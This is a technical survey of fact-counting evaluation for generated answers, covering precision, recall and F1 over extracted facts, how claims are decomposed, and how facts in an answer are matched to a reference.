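# Scoring Generated Answers by Counting Matched, Added and Missing Facts Against a Reference

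## Counting facts instead of judging the whole answer

Fact counting is a way to score an answer generated by a language model. An evaluator breaks that answer and a trusted answer to the same question into single facts, then counts the facts that the two share, the facts that the generated answer adds and the facts that it leaves out. The score is calculated from these counts.

The evaluator starts with a question, a *reference answer*, which they treat as correct and complete, and the *generated answer* under test. A *judge*, usually another language model and sometimes a smaller classifier, compares the two answers. The quickest method is to ask the judge for an *overall verdict*, a single label or grade for the whole answer. Fact counting narrows the judge's job to listing the facts in each text and deciding whether the other text states each one. A *fact* here is a short statement of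 one piece of information that a reader could check on its own. Papers also call it a claim, an atomic fact, a factoid or a nugget.

### Why comparing words is not enough

Older automatic scores need no judge because they only compare strings of words. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (Choi, Yun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates three of these scores with one example. The question is "What is the capital of France?", the generated answer is "Paris" and the reference is "The capital of France is Paris".

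- Exact match gives 1 only if the two strings are identical once case, punctuation and articles are out of the way. Here it gives 0.
- Containment gives 1 if either string sits inside the other. Here it gives 1.
- ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and combines the two fractions. Here the sequence is one word long, which is all of the answer but only a sixth of the reference, and the score is 0.29.

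So a correct answer gets 0, 1 or 0.29, depending on which score is used, and a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers test detectors for false model output, collects cases where ROUGE-L fails on short questions. One question asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model answers with a full sentence naming Jane Austen and the year 1813. That sentence scores about 0.15 by the formula above. The study follows earlier work in counting an answer as correct only if it reaches 0.3, so this one fails. Another question asks how many episodes a television season had. The model's "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against a reference of "24 episodes" and passes. On a question about what a topographic map shows, "Elevation" scores zero against "Relief", although the study treats the two as equivalent.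 The most common failure was a low score for a correct answer that was longer than the reference.

Word-matching scores do worse on longer answers. Choi and colleagues compared these scores with human annotations of answers from eight language models. Containment had a correlation of 0.369 with the human score on questions with one definite answer, but only 0.014 on open-ended questions. ROUGE-L's correlation fell from 0.357 to 0.209. Some of that drop may have little to do with word matching. The human score averaged completeness, conciseness and support in the retrieved documents, so it did not measure agreement with the reference, and Choi and colleagues blame references that cover only part of what a good answer could contain. Incomplete references will also hurt fact counting, because it too depends on the reference.

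This problem predates current models. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) studied ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations and get paragraph-length replies. They submitted two fake systems to the public leaderboard. One repeated the question five times as its answer and got a ROUGE-L score of 16.9 out of 100. The other returned the answer to a random unrelated question and scored 15.5. RAG, a real system that looked up documents and wrote answers from them, scored 14.1. On a separate set of questions, the longest human-written answer scored 21.2 and their best system scored 24.4, yet readers who compared the two side by side preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

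Evaluators have tried to improve string matching. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) tests a system that answers operational questions at a scientific facility. The paper rejects verbatim matching of the whole response as uninformative and instead searches the response for short key phrases. The phrase scores still underestimated correctness.

A language model acting as judge can accept a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the judge labelled each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal, and on 200 answers its labels agreed with people's far better than ROUGE-L did (0.723 against 0.142). The sample deliberately favoured cases where the two methods disagreed, so the gap on ordinary data is probably smaller. These labels suit the short factual answers tested there, but a paragraph is usually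 only partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies of people mixed supported with unsupported information. They show two generated biographies, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and the other with 10.0%, which would both score zero under a rule that requires every fact to be supported.

### Three counts and three formulas

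Once the judge has the facts of both texts, each fact falls under one of three counts.

A *true positive* (TP) is a fact in the generated answer that the reference supports. A *false positive* (FP) is a fact in the generated answer that the reference does not support, even if it is true. A *false negative* (FN) is a fact in the reference that the generated answer does not state.

Statistics also uses a fourth count, the true negatives, but it cannot be made for facts. When a program picks out photographs of dogs, each cat it passes over is a true negative, and someone can count the cats. For facts, the true negatives would be everything the answer rightly leaves out. An answer about Einstein's birth rightly leaves out the boiling point of water, the population of Peru and countless other facts absent from the reference, and nobody can list them all. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that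 were right, therefore cannot be calculated, because it needs the true negatives. Picking some very large number for them would not help, since every answer, including a blank one, would then score close to 100%.

Precision, recall and F1 do without them:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}} = \frac{TP}{TP + 0.5\,(FP + FN)}$$

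Precision is the share of the answer's facts that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's facts that the answer contains. (Using the same TP in both formulas assumes that the number of shared facts is the same whether one counts them in the answer or in the reference.) F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value. If an answer contains one of the reference's ten facts and nothing else, its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.1. The ordinary average of these is 0.55, while F1 is 0.18.

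The documentation of Ragas, an open-source library for testing applications built on language models, has one example of all three counts. In *Answer Correctness*, the reference is "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany" and the generated answer is "Einstein was born in Spain in 1879".

| Fact | In the reference? | In the generated answer? | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein was born in 1879 | yes | yes | true positive |
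| Einstein was born in Spain | no | yes | false positive |
| Einstein was born in Germany | yes | no | false negative |

Precision and recall are both 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, and F1 is 1/(1 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.5. The model's one mistake, the country, counts twice because the wrong country is an added fact and the right one is a missing fact.

The same page gives a correct answer for comparison, "In 1879, Einstein was born in Germany". Both of its facts match and nothing is extra or missing, so F1 is 1.0. ROUGE-L gives both answers the same score, 5/7 or about 0.71, because each shares a sequence of five words with the seven-word reference ("Einstein was born in 1879" for the wrong answer, "Einstein was born in Germany" for the right one).

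The 0.5 is only the factual part of the Ragas score. *Answer Correctness* takes a weighted average of F1 and semantic similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two texts, so the number the library prints for this example may not be 0.5. A newer metric, described in Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, reports F1 alone, or precision or recall if the user prefers. In its example, the answer places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and the reference also gives a height of 1000 feet. Precision is 1.0 and F1 is 0.67, so recall must be 0.5. The separate precision and recall figures show that the answer is incomplete but contains nothing unsupported.

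### Where the method comes from

Precision and recall come from document retrieval, where precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant and recall is the share of relevant documents that are returned. Either one alone is easy to game. A search that returns the whole collection has perfect recall, and a search that returns only one safe hit will nearly always have perfect precision. In 1979 C. J. van Rijsbergen published the measure behind today's F-scores, which combines the two and lets the evaluator choose their relative weights. F1 weights them equally.

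Prose answers, unlike documents, do not come divided into units that can be counted. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes this problem in a pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?". For each question, human assessors listed information nuggets, which are facts that an assessor could judge as either present in a response or absent. This made recall straightforward to calculate, but precision also requires the total number of facts in the response, which assessors found too difficult to count. Voorhees gives the example of the fragment "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", where it is unclear how many concepts there are. Recall alone was not enough, because a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire document collection. The pilot therefore used length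 as a crude substitute for precision, lowering the score of any response that exceeded an allowance of 100 characters per correct nugget.

The scheme ranked systems much as the assessors' own impressions did, and the plan was to use it that year in the question-answering track of TREC, NIST's series of retrieval evaluations. According to NIST's *Proceedings*, the track's main task had factoid, list and definition questions, and each type was scored separately.

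Researchers who evaluated summaries were meanwhile trying to rely less on impressions of overlap. At the Document Understanding Conference, a judge would compare a summary with a single human-written model and estimate, to the nearest 20%, how much of each unit's meaning the summary expressed. People who repeated such judgments agreed with their own earlier ones only 82% of the time. In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau proposed summary content units in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*. These are pieces of meaning no bigger than a clause, which an annotator identifies by comparing several human summaries. In their example, four summaries mention the Lockerbie bombing. Three use the word "indicted" and one uses "accused", but all four express the fact that two Libyans were officially accused of the bombing, so that is one unit with a weight of 4. Three date the indictment to 1991,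 which is a separate unit with a weight of 3. Van Halteren and Teufel had counted similar units, called factoids, a year earlier. This line of work contributed matching by meaning across different wordings, and the idea that a reference can draw on several people because no single summary is the best one.

FActScore supplied the half that Voorhees had gone without, precision over the facts that an answer actually contains. Min and colleagues, who credit summary content units as a model for their atomic facts, generated biographies of 183 people with three systems. The language model InstructGPT split each text into atomic facts and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then checked every relevant fact against English Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports:

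$$f(y) = \frac{\text{facts in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{all facts in } y}$$

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Biographies averaged between 26 and 41 facts, and human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that uses a model to check the facts. Its best variants came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but the best variant differed depending on the system being tested.

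Two choices in FActScore apply to fact counting in general. First, Min and colleagues check whether a particular source supports a fact, not whether the fact is true in an absolute sense, so a true statement can count as a false positive. Second, they assume that whether the source supports a fact is not debatable, that every fact counts equally, and that pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates these assumptions for an open-source version. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit them fairly well, but Min and colleagues do not recommend the score for nuanced or debatable material.

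They left recall to future work. In their own example, a generated biography of Mary I of England has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A system could also raise its score by writing less or declining to answer. Much of the later work doesn't measure recall either. *LongRecall* (2025), which proposes a way to measure recall in long texts, finds that such methods have focused primarily on precision.

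Recall is also hard to measure against a whole encyclopaedia, since no answer should contain all of it. A reference answer is short enough to split into facts, so Ragas has the judge split both the reference and the generated answer (the user can set how finely). The judge then checks the facts by natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text, if true, makes a statement true, a relation called *entailment*. With a list from each side, Ragas can count false negatives as well as false positives, so the automatic score includes recall based on facts, and its precision no longer depends on counting characters. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* now lists the metric with the same steps and formulas, though the OECD does not vet or endorse what it lists.

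## Breaking the reference and the answer into facts

Precision and recall both divide by a number of facts, and that number depends heavily on how the text is split. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) had the same model split 396 chatbot answers into facts using three published sets of instructions. The average number of facts per answer was 18, 23 or 58, depending on the instructions.

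Most methods share the same steps, though the order varies. The judge splits the text into sentences and the sentences into facts, rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own, drops anything that can't be checked, and removes duplicates. Most of the research comes from fact-checking, where a model compares the facts with Wikipedia or search results instead of a reference answer, but the extraction works the same way.

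### From a text to a list of facts

Splitting into sentences is easy for ordinary prose and harder for lists, whose items may mean nothing without the line that introduces them. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a generated biography of the singer Mindy Smith. The extraction model listed bare song titles, such as "One Moment More", as facts, and the checker marked them as supported, even though a bare title makes no statement that could be right or wrong. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 300 extracted facts, and both judged 24 of them not to be claims.

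Next the judge splits each sentence into facts. If it splits too little, a fact with several parts can pass when only one of them matches. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found compound claims marked as supported on partial evidence.

If the judge splits a sentence too much, the pieces may no longer mean what the sentence meant. Hu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that North America, Europe and Asia together surround the Arctic Ocean. Splitting it into three facts makes each continent surround the ocean by itself. Links between facts can also disappear. Another of their examples is a claim that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticised Emmanuel Macron's comments on Islam. The extracted facts covered the cancellations and the deportations but not their link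 to Khan's criticism. Hu and colleagues repair this by repeating the cause in both facts, but a wrong cause would then count as two errors.

The judge may also correct a mistake while extracting facts, so that the mistake is never counted. *FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that calls Sydney the capital of Australia. A model might extract from it the fact that Sydney is the capital of New South Wales. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund turned into four facts saying that they did not.

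Invented and corrected facts can be filtered out with little extra work. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends comparing each extracted fact with its source text and discarding any that the text does not support. With one extraction method, this removed an average of 1.2 facts out of 43.5. The filter cannot recover facts that the judge missed.

Each fact also has to make sense on its own, because the judge will later compare it with the other text without seeing the surrounding facts. FActScore's extraction does not replace pronouns. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of Lanny Flaherty, which leaves him unidentified. A missing condition is harder to spot because the fact can look complete. Mitra and colleagues imagine a forecast that net sales will reach 30 million if growth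 in 2024 matches growth in 2023. A careless extraction yields "The growth rate of 2024 is the same as in 2023", which was only a condition in the forecast.

VeriScore, the method of Song and colleagues, handles pronouns by giving the model up to three sentences before the current sentence and up to one after it. When the text answers a question, the model is also given the question. This matters most for short answers, because "Paris" states a fact only when paired with a question about the capital of France.

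### Which statements to keep

FActScore and SAFE, a later method built on it, extract every claim in an answer. Song and colleagues object that this fills the list with statements such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". VeriScore extracts only verifiable facts and skips advice, fiction and subjective opinion. Each fact must describe "a single event or state with all necessary modifiers", such as the time and place. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is an event, and "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA" is a state.

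The rule does distinguish between kinds of text. GPT-4's biographies yielded about two verifiable facts per sentence, while its short stories yielded 0.03. Three raters also compared VeriScore's lists of facts with SAFE's on 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. That comparison was a little unfair to SAFE because, to save time and money, Song and colleagues left out its relevance check, which is meant to discard facts not worth checking.

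A strict rule can also drop things that matter. Hu and colleagues show that VeriScore extracted nothing from the final sentence of an answer about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, although the sentence named what the aircraft's success will depend on. Excluding advice is a bigger problem for some uses. When the question is what a patient should do, advice is the answer, so applying VeriScore's rule to the reference would delete the part that matters most.

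Evaluators also need to decide whether to filter out irrelevant statements. Amatya and colleagues asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model had no information about him and wrote about garden designers in general, which produced facts such as "Garden designers design and plan gardens." A web search supports these facts, so VeriScore gives credit for them. A reference answer about Suarez would not contain them, so fact counting treats them as false positives. A relevance filter would remove them and raise the answer's precision, so an evaluator who wants to penalise off-topic material should leave it in. Relevance filters also make mistakes. When the two human labellers in the same audit agreed with each other, they confirmed the filter's decision for 99% of the facts it had kept as relevant but only 55% of those it had removed as irrelevant.

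Extraction can also produce duplicate facts. From one biography, VeriScore extracted both "Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader" and the same sentence with "an" for "a", and counted each as supported. SAFE produced subtler overlap from a text about Longwood House, where each fact after the first contains the one before it: the house is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best such museums, and it is one of the best in the world.

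Listing the same fact more than once changes the score. If an answer has three facts and one is wrong, its precision is 2/3, but if the judge lists the wrong fact three times, precision falls to 2/5. The evaluator can catch most duplicates by testing whether one fact on the list entails another and keeping the more specific of the two. However, answers then lose some partial credit. For example, if an answer's facts are that Longwood House is a Napoleonic museum and that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world, the evaluator keeps only the second. If that fact is wrong but the first is right, the answer gets no credit for the first.

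### Atomicity and coverage

Ragas has two settings for extracting facts. *Atomicity* controls how small the facts are, and *coverage* controls how much of the text's information the extracted facts retain. At high atomicity, the documentation's example sentence about Albert Einstein becomes three facts: he was a German theoretical physicist, he developed the theory of relativity, and he contributed to quantum mechanics. At low atomicity, the sentence remains one fact.

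| Sentence | Setting | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was a Polish and naturalized-French physicist and chemist who did pioneering research on radioactivity | High coverage | She was a Polish physicist; she was a naturalized-French physicist; she was a chemist; she conducted pioneering research on radioactivity |
| The same | Low coverage | She was a physicist; she conducted research on radioactivity |
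| Charles Babbage was an English mathematician, philosopher, inventor, and mechanical engineer | High atomicity, high coverage | He was an English mathematician; he was a philosopher; he was an inventor; he was a mechanical engineer |
| The same | Low atomicity, low coverage | He was an English mathematician; he was an inventor |

Low coverage makes the score more forgiving in two ways. First, an answer is no longer penalized for omitting details that have dropped out of the reference's list. For example, an answer that calls Babbage an English mathematician and inventor has a recall of 2/4 at the high settings and 2/2 at the low ones. This example does not really show low atomicity, because the low settings remove two facts and leave the other two as small as before. Second, errors go unpenalized if they drop out of the answer's list. An answer that called Curie a Brazilian physicist could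 pass, because her nationality is not on either list. Ragas recommends the high settings for detailed analysis and the low ones when only the key information matters, as in a summary.

How finely a text is split into facts changes the score, even when the split loses no information. Suppose the reference is "Charles Babbage was an English mathematician, philosopher, inventor, and mechanical engineer. He was born in 1791." The first sentence contains four facts and the second contains one. One answer states only the first sentence, and another states only the second.

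| | Recall, reference split into five facts | Recall, reference split into two sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with the first sentence only | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| Answer with the second sentence only | 1/5 | 1/2 |

Both answers have a precision of 1.0, so the first one's F1 is 0.89 under the fine split, far ahead of the second's, and 0.67 under the coarse split, where the two tie. Both results are valid. They differ because every fact counts equally, which makes a sentence's weight the number of facts it is split into. The fine split therefore gives Babbage's occupations four times the weight of his birth year. An evaluator who thinks the two sentences matter equally should not use the fine split without adding weights.

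Researchers disagree on how small a fact should be. Mitra and colleagues count a sentence that gives both the date and the city of the International Olympic Committee's founding as two facts. Under VeriScore's rule, the sentence is one fact, an event with its modifiers, and it counts as supported only if every part is supported. This choice changes the score in the earlier Einstein example, where the answer had the right birth year but the wrong country and F1 was 0.5. Under VeriScore's rule, the reference and the answer would each contain one fact, the two would not match, and F1 would be 0.

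*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* also found that a text's FActScore depended on the method used to split the text into facts. Two scores are therefore comparable only if both used the same method, and a published score means little without the settings.

### How well models do it

Models and people often split text into claims in similar ways. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators each broke 277 sentences into claims and got the same number of claims for 211 of them. ChatGPT usually produced more claims when the numbers differed. For the 211 sentences with equal numbers, the claims were also worded similarly, with a word overlap of 0.88.

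A matching number does not mean that the facts are good ones. Mitra and colleagues rate extracted facts on several qualities, each as low, medium or high:

- atomicity, whether the fact makes one statement only
- sufficiency, whether a reader can understand it without the original text
- fabrication, whether it adds or corrects anything
- coverage, whether the list as a whole leaves anything out
- redundancy, whether the list repeats itself

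Mitra and colleagues' benchmark has 733 complex claims. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 generated the facts, and human annotators reviewed and corrected them. To test whether a model could rate the facts, Mitra and colleagues compared its ratings with people's on a separate synthetic set that contained deliberate errors. The correlations were moderate for redundancy (0.52 to 0.56, depending on the measure), somewhat lower for coverage, atomicity and fabrication (0.34 to 0.45), and at most 0.14 for sufficiency. A model's ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether a fact stands alone, which an evaluator has to check by reading the facts.

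Claims whose facts contained little fabrication also received more accurate verdicts. Redundancy made almost no difference, but that result does not carry over to fact counting, where repeating a fact changes the count. Mitra and colleagues called a whole claim false if any of its facts was false, so repeating a fact could not change the verdict.

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, turns similar qualities into three formulas. For a claim $c$ that a model has split into facts $a_1, \ldots, a_n$:

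$$\text{Completeness} = P(\text{the facts together entail } c)$$

$$\text{Correctness} = \frac{\text{number of facts that } c \text{ entails}}{n}$$

$$\text{Semantic entropy} = -\sum_{C} P(C)\,\log P(C)$$

An entailment model supplies the probability in the first formula and the decisions in the second. For the third, it puts two facts in the same cluster $C$ if either entails the other, and $P(C)$ is the share of the facts in that cluster. The entropy is log 4, about 1.39, for four unrelated facts, and 0 for four paraphrases of one fact or for an unsplit claim.

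Entropy is useful only alongside completeness and correctness. Llama-3.2-3B had the highest entropy in Huang's comparison, 2.62, but its lists were only 24% complete and 11% correct. It produced many different facts, but few came from the text. Qwen3-32B had an entropy of 0.32, with 96% completeness and 95% correctness. Low entropy is not a problem here, because the claims in the test set split into only 1.5 facts on average.

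The scores need some caution. Huang trained the entailment model on artificial examples made from 180 Wikipedia summaries. It was right 99% of the time on similar examples but only 72% on MultiNLI, a standard entailment test on which four ordinary models reached 81% to 94%. Huang also trained small extraction models with the three scores as their reward, so their good results on those scores are not surprising. Passing these models' facts to existing fact-checkers was a more independent test, and all seven fact-checkers did slightly or clearly worse with the largest model's facts than with the unsplit claims.

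*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares extraction methods with human work. People and three Gemini models wrote out the facts in the same 635 examples, taken from model answers to questions about videos. The comparison pairs each fact with its closest counterpart and measures how much their words overlap. Gemini 3 Pro achieved the best result, an F1 of 81.8 out of 100, by working one sentence at a time and replacing pronouns in a separate step before splitting the sentence into facts. It scored 79.8 without the pronoun step, 78.8 with both jobs in a single prompt, and 80.1 when it kept the separate step but extracted facts from the whole answer at once.

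These differences are small, and the measure gives a fact a lower score if it says the same thing in different words. When a single prompt did both jobs, all three models did slightly better working on the whole answer than sentence by sentence. The separate step for pronouns has better support, since leaving it out lowered F1 for every model with both approaches.

Some sentences are ambiguous, so they have no single correct extraction. Claimify, the method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), looks for sentences with several plausible readings where the context does not settle which is right. The source text entailed 99% of the facts that Claimify extracted, and Claimify had the best coverage of the methods tested.

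### When splitting helps the checking

Splitting has had mixed results, though it should make checking easier because a short fact is simpler to judge than a paragraph. Hu and colleagues tested it on sentences from Wikipedia. MiniCheck, a strong checker, had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims) of 80.0% on whole sentences, but only 71.1% with FActScore's splitting. A weaker checker, AlignScore, improved from 54.8% to 56.9%.

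They explain this as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity $k$, with $k_o$ for the original and $k_d$ for the simpler facts. Let $e_r$ be the chance of an error from searching for evidence once, and $E$ the combined error from splitting and from all the searches that the facts require. The gain from splitting is

$$A(k_d)\,(1 - E) - A(k_o)\,(1 - e_r)$$

A strong checker already does well on the original text, so simpler facts help it little, and splitting still adds errors. Splitting can help more with longer texts. Hu and colleagues made texts of one to nine joined sentences and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of facts. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine facts. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six facts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

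Other studies also differ on whether splitting claims helps. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent benefit from splitting, at two to four times the cost. On claims about numbers, splitting helped in *QuanTemp* (2024), most of all when a claim was partly right, but hurt in *Think Right, Not More* (2025), where some sub-questions were about side issues. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers did not perform best on the smallest facts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, calls the evidence mixed and found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.

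Most of these experiments make splitting look worse than it would in fact counting, because they merge the results into one label for the whole claim, often rejecting the claim if a single fact is unsupported. One bad extraction can then change that label, while in a count of twenty facts it changes precision by about 0.05. Fact counting also removes part of $E$ because it uses the other text as evidence and doesn't have to search for any.

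In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when every fact came with its own matching evidence, but had almost no effect when every fact came with the same evidence for the whole claim. Fact counting is closer to the second case, since the judge compares each fact with the entire reference. Reference answers are usually short, which should help, but this result still makes the information the counts give about an answer a better reason for splitting than easier checking.

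### Extracting the reference's facts once

The judge has to extract facts from the generated answer at every run because the answer is new each time. Ragas also has the judge split the reference at every run, even though the reference doesn't change. The alternative is to extract the reference's facts once, have someone check them, and reuse the same list, much as the NIST assessors wrote down their nuggets for each question.

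How much this matters depends on how much the lists vary between runs. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists for fewer than half of them. That is a strict test, because a single reworded fact makes two lists differ. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) instead measured overlap, the number of claims two lists share divided by the number of distinct claims across the two. Three extractions from the same text overlapped by 0.79 on average for one model's reasoning and by 0.89 for another's. At 0.79, two lists of 25 claims share about 22. Extraction was less stable in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), where a model had the harder task of extracting the legal issues from 50 court judgments. The agreement between its two runs had an F1 of 78.3%, compared with 88.1% between two human experts.

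Small differences in how the judge splits the text can change the score. If the judge splits the Babbage reference into five facts on one run, the answer with only the first sentence has a recall of 4/5. If it keeps "inventor and mechanical engineer" together as one fact on the next run, there are four facts and the same answer has a recall of 3/4. An evaluator comparing two systems could easily mistake a difference of this size for an improvement.

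A frozen list of reference facts gives every system the same denominator for recall. It also makes human checking practical, since a person reads each reference's facts once instead of after every run. Reusing the list saves computing time too, because the reference's facts don't have to be extracted again. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore makes about 60 calls, 14 of them for extraction, and takes about 100 seconds for an average response of 14 sentences.

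Freezing the reference list also has a drawback. Errors that vary from run to run partly cancel out over many questions, but an error in a frozen list affects every answer's score in the same direction. If the judge missed a fact in the reference, no answer will ever lose recall for omitting it. A person therefore needs to check the list before it is frozen and again whenever the reference changes. Precision will still vary between runs because the answer's own list isn't frozen. Repeating the extraction on a sample of answers shows how much it varies.

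## Deciding whether two texts state the same fact

Once the judge has split both texts into facts, it has to decide which facts they share. There are two common designs. In a *whole-text check*, the judge takes one fact at a time and decides whether the full text of the other answer or reference entails it. In *list matching*, the judge pairs the items in the two lists of facts that mean the same thing. The two designs mostly agree on simple facts but disagree when the texts divide the same information differently or give it with different precision.

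### Checking each fact against the whole text

A whole-text check measures precision by checking each of the answer's facts against the full reference, and recall by checking each of the reference's facts against the full answer. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) grades generated summaries this way. The judge is given one fact and one text and labels the fact "supported" or "not supported". The prompt allows paraphrase and accepts support from anywhere in the text, but numbers and dates must match exactly or be equivalent. The recall prompt is nearly the same as the precision prompt, with the texts swapped.

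*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) uses the same design to score what models write when asked for everything they know about a subject. For precision, the judge checks each fact against only the ten most relevant passages from a large collection of Wikipedia and web texts. It sometimes rejects a fact because the search missed the right passage, which can't happen when the judge reads the whole of a short reference answer. For recall, the judge checks whether the model's complete list of facts, taken together, entails the reference fact.

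An answer with 20 facts and a reference with 25 need 45 checks.

### Matching two lists

Comparing every pair from those two lists would take 500 checks. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) avoids this on a benchmark of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. A program first scores every pair by the words the two items share, which takes little compute. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap, and the judge checks only those pairs. Any item in the answer without a partner counts as wrong.

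The pairing step reintroduces some of the problems of word matching. Suppose the reference lists "The company cut 200 jobs" and "The company opened a plant in Ohio", and the answer lists "The firm laid off 200 workers" and "The company cut prices". The two sentences about job losses share only two words, while "The company cut 200 jobs" and "The company cut prices" share three. Choosing the highest total overlap therefore pairs the job cuts with the price cuts (0.82 in total, against 0.73 for the right pairing). The judge correctly rejects both pairs, so the method misses the one real match. This matters less for ListQA, where many items are names, than it would for sentences.

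A judge can also do the pairing itself. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o both lists in one prompt. For each item on one list, it returns the matching item on the other, or "None". The lists contain descriptions of errors in a summary, not facts from an answer, but the task is similar. In one example, the summary mentions a gold mine in the north of Peru. A model reported three errors: the source text doesn't say that the mine is in the north, the summary leaves out an officer's death, and the text doesn't name the mineral. The human list had Peru, gold and the north. The judge paired the two items about the north and the two about gold, leaving the officer's death and Peru unmatched, so precision and recall are both 2/3.

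Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran warn that a judge shown a whole list tends to accept all of it when most items look plausible. Requiring the judge to name a match for each item should reduce this tendency, because it then has to decide on each item separately.

*JANUS* (2026) skips extracting facts from the answer. Its judge receives six numbered source facts and the answer split into sentences, and lists which of those facts each sentence states, which may be none, one or several. This is enough to measure recall but not precision, because a sentence that matches no source fact could contain one unsupported fact or five.

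### Where the designs disagree

The table shows how the two designs score four pairs of texts.

| Case | Reference | Answer | Whole-text check | One-to-one list matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Einstein was born in 1879 | 1879 was the year of Einstein's birth | Precision 1/1, recall 1/1 | The same |
| Compound fact | Einstein was born in Germany in 1879 | Einstein was born in Germany; Einstein was born in 1879 | Precision 2/2, recall 1/1 | Precision 1/2, recall 1/1 if the judge accepts a partial pair, otherwise 0 for both |
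| Numbers that nearly agree | The tower is 330 metres tall | The tower is 324 metres tall | 0 for both, unless the prompt allows a tolerance | The same |
| Vaguer statement | Einstein was born on 14 March 1879 | Einstein was born in 1879 | Precision 1/1, recall 0/1 | 1/1 for both or 0/1 for both, depending on the judge |

Paraphrase causes the least trouble, although judges are sometimes too literal. Peisakhovsky and colleagues give the example of a model that flags "spacecraft" because the source text has "probe".

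A whole-text check handles compound facts better because the judge can combine two of the answer's facts to support one in the reference. One-to-one matching can't do this, so it penalizes an answer for splitting its information into smaller facts. Many-to-one matching, which lets several facts share a partner, avoids this penalty, but if the answer repeats a matching fact five times, all five copies match and precision goes up. Peisakhovsky and colleagues therefore let several items match the same partner but count that partner only once, while every repeat still adds to the denominator. This stops a model from raising its precision by repeating itself, but the answer in the table would still get 1/2. A whole-text check lets repetition raise precision because it accepts every copy of a supported fact. Using the same extraction settings for both texts makes it less common for one text to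 combine facts that the other splits, and removing duplicates first makes either kind of matching safer.

For numbers, an evaluator has to choose a rule. Jiang and colleagues require an exact match or an equivalent. The judge prompt in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) instead sets a limit on the relative error:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{|\text{response} - \text{reference}|}{\text{mean}(\text{response}, \text{reference})}$$

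The relative error between 324 and 330 metres is 6/327, or 1.8%, so the two heights match under a 5% limit but not under a 1% limit. This kind of tolerance shouldn't apply to years. The relative error between 1879 and 1897 is just under 1%, so an answer that gave Einstein's birth year as 1897 instead of 1879 could pass.

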